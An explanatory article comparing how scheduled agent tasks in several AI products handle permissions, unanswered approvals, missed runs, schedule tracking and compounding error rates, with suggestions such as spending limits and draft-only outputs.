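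Anthropic does not say which mode a scheduled shortcut in Claude in Chrome uses. If scheduled runs use the mode last chosen in the side panel, someone who picks "Skip all approvals" for an errand on Thursday also removes the checks from Friday's scheduled run. A user can also choose "Always allow actions on this site", an ongoing permission that they can revoke in the extension's settings, which also show a history of permissions.

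According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* (November 2026), connected apps act within the permissions the user has granted. Those permissions can have defaults for a whole account or workspace, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. A user who loosens a default to suit one conversation may therefore also loosen it for a task that runs at night. OpenAI's guide to scheduled tasks does not mention the cloud browser, so it is uncertain how far the browser's separate website permissions apply to those tasks.

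### When nobody answers

A ChatGPT task that needs approval pauses until the user reviews it. In Cowork, a scheduled task that needs a tool that is set to "Always ask" may wait for an answer or finish without the tool. A Monday briefing would be late if the task waited, but if the task finished without the calendar, the briefing may look complete and leave out a meeting. Anthropic does not explain what determines which of these happens, or how long a task waits.

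Microsoft says Copilot Tasks may pause and ask for input but gives no time limit. Anthropic does not say what happens to a scheduled run in Claude in Chrome if Claude needs permission while the user is asleep.

In Claude Code, a local scheduled run that needs permission stalls until the user opens the session and answers. Anthropic suggests running the task once while watching and choosing "always allow" for each request, so that later runs skip most of the prompts. The user can see and revoke the saved approvals for each task. Tasks that run in the cloud have no approval prompts during a run.

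None of the four products' guides explains whether the software runs a missed task later. According to TechRadar's *Claude Cowork can now handle all your recurring work tasks*, Cowork used to skip tasks while the computer was asleep and run them once it woke. Most Cowork schedules now run on Anthropic's servers, but a task that uses a folder on the user's computer still needs that computer to be awake.

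When the computer wakes, the Claude Code app checks the past seven days and starts one catch-up run for each task that missed any runs. A task set for 9 a.m. may therefore run at 11 p.m., so Anthropic suggests adding an instruction such as skipping the work after 5 p.m. Under the same rule, a daily grocery task would order one day's food after six days with the laptop closed, instead of six days' worth.

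| Product | Permissions for a scheduled run | If nobody answers | Where to manage schedules | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Not described | Not described for scheduled runs | Shortcuts in the extension's settings | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Claude Cowork | The task's own approval mode, where available | Waits, or finishes without the tool | "Scheduled" page | Anthropic, November 2026 |
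| Copilot Tasks | May include approvals given at setup | May pause; time limit not described | Tasks view | Microsoft, July 2026 |
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | Permissions of the connected apps | Pauses until the user reviews the request | "Scheduled" page | OpenAI, November 2026 |

### Keeping track of schedules

Cowork, Copilot Tasks and ChatGPT each have a page where users can see, edit, pause or delete scheduled tasks. Cowork and ChatGPT also keep past runs there. In Claude in Chrome, according to Artificial Corner, schedules appear among the saved shortcuts, where users can edit or delete them. Anthropic does not describe a way to pause a schedule, although it has a switch that presumably turns it off. Someone who uses both Claude in Chrome and Cowork has to check two lists.

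Deleting a task does not always remove everything connected with it. Microsoft has separate controls for the stored cookies and for what Copilot remembers from tasks, so a user who no longer wants the hotel task should check those too. In ChatGPT, deleting the conversation only pauses its task.

ChatGPT users may also find a task they never created. Connecting a bank account to ChatGPT Finances can add a "Weekly finances update", which the user has to pause or delete to stop it. OpenAI limits active tasks to between three and 15 on the main plans.

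Users may also want to check when the next run is due. In *I tried setting up scheduled tasks in Copilot Cowork*, Keema (2026) asked for World Cup results every day at 08:00, but Copilot Cowork listed the next run at 17:00 Japanese time. The nine-hour gap matches the difference between Japanese time and Universal Time. Keema could not tell whether other users had the same problem, or whether only the display was wrong. A delay like this would hardly matter for a news summary, but a task that books a restaurant table might run after all the tables are taken.

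### How small error rates add up

Suppose each run has a 2% chance of a harmful mistake, independent of every other run. The chance that a weekly task gets through a year without one is 0.98 multiplied by itself 52 times, so the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.98^52 ≈ 65%.

The yearly risk of at least one harmful mistake is about 22% for a monthly task and more than 99.9% for a daily task. To keep that risk at 5% for a weekly task, the agent could make a harmful mistake in only about one run in 1,000.

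Tasks that respond to events can reach such totals much faster. ChatGPT can run them up to 30 times an hour, for example when new emails arrive. With 30 runs and a 2% error rate per run, the chance of at least one mistake in an hour is about 45%.

The 2% is an assumption, since none of these companies publishes a rate of harmful mistakes per scheduled run. The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, so the true yearly risk could be lower or higher than 65%.

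The chance that a task goes wrong at least once in a year is lower if the mistakes cluster in a few tasks. If two of 100 weekly tasks have a badly worded instruction that goes wrong every time, and the other 98 always work, the average error rate is still 2% per run, but only 2% of the tasks have a mistake during the year. Those two go wrong 52 times each. Testing a task before scheduling it would probably reveal such a fault.

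The risk is higher if each task has a particular week when it fails. A weekly grocery order might work all year except at Christmas, when the shop changes its delivery days. That is one failure in 52 runs, or about 1.9%, but it is certain to happen every year, and a test run in March would not reveal it.

One run can also affect the next. ChatGPT's monitoring tasks can use information from earlier runs, so if a task records the old hotel price as $380 instead of $480, it may ignore the $390 offer every night. Each scheduled run in Cowork is a separate session, so such a mistake is less likely to carry over, but an error in the saved instructions still affects every run.

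### Expiry dates, spending limits, drafts and change reports

An approval that expires makes the user think about the task again. In the business version of Copilot Cowork, "Don't ask again" covers similar actions only in the current conversation, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* (June 2026). "Always allow" in Mistral's Work agent lasts for one session, according to its *Safety and approvals*. Neither expiry is designed for a weekly task. Keema found that Copilot Cowork starts a new conversation for each run by default but can also continue the same one. By default, then, the approval would lapse after every run. If the runs share a conversation, it might never lapse, though Microsoft doesn't discuss this combination.

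None of the four products' guides describes an approval that expires on a chosen date or after a number of runs. ChatGPT comes closest, because its monitoring tasks can stop when a condition is met and inactive tasks may pause automatically. For the hotel, the natural expiry date is 10 June, when free cancellation ends. But a user who forgets to renew a useful task would lose it. Very short approvals mean frequent requests, and in Anthropic's experiment with programmers, testers who had already answered 50 or more requests rarely refused a dangerous one. A task that asks every day would reach 50 requests in about seven weeks, although the testers answered theirs in a single session.

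None of the four guides describes a spending limit for purchases in scheduled tasks. Microsoft lets companies limit how much employees use Copilot Cowork, but this controls what the company pays Microsoft, not what Copilot spends in shops. A user could give the hotel a prepaid card with $420 on it. After a $390 booking, the card would have too little left for another, so the task couldn't keep rebooking. The user could still end up paying for both the original room and the new one, because the original booking is on a different card.

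Drafts work better for messages than for hotel rates, because an email can usually wait until morning. OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* tells users to run a task once, improve the result and then schedule it, and its sample instruction for daily meeting briefs ends "without sending messages or changing events". Anthropic's guide from late 2025 has a similar prompt for email replies, and Microsoft's announcement describes an evening task that leaves draft replies ready to send. But an instruction in a prompt works only if the model follows it. In Cowork, setting the email connector's sending tool to "Always ask" is more reliable. If the run then finishes without using the tool, the emails stay unsent, as the user wanted. The user still has to read the drafts, and at ten a night, or 70 a week, a busy user may start sending them unread.

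A report that lists only what changed since the last run is quicker to read than a full report. ChatGPT's monitoring tasks notify the user when they find a relevant change, and Anthropic's late-2025 guide includes a sample prompt for having Claude note anything new on a competitor's website. For the hotel, a useful report might read "$390, but free cancellation now ends on 1 June". None of the companies describes a report that also lists changes to the model or the permissions.

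If the agent has already rebooked, such a report can't prevent a mistake, but the user may still have time to cancel the new room. The user also has to know that the task is still running. A ChatGPT task can finish without posting an update, so a week with no messages may mean that the hotel's price hasn't changed or that the task has been waiting for an approval since Monday.
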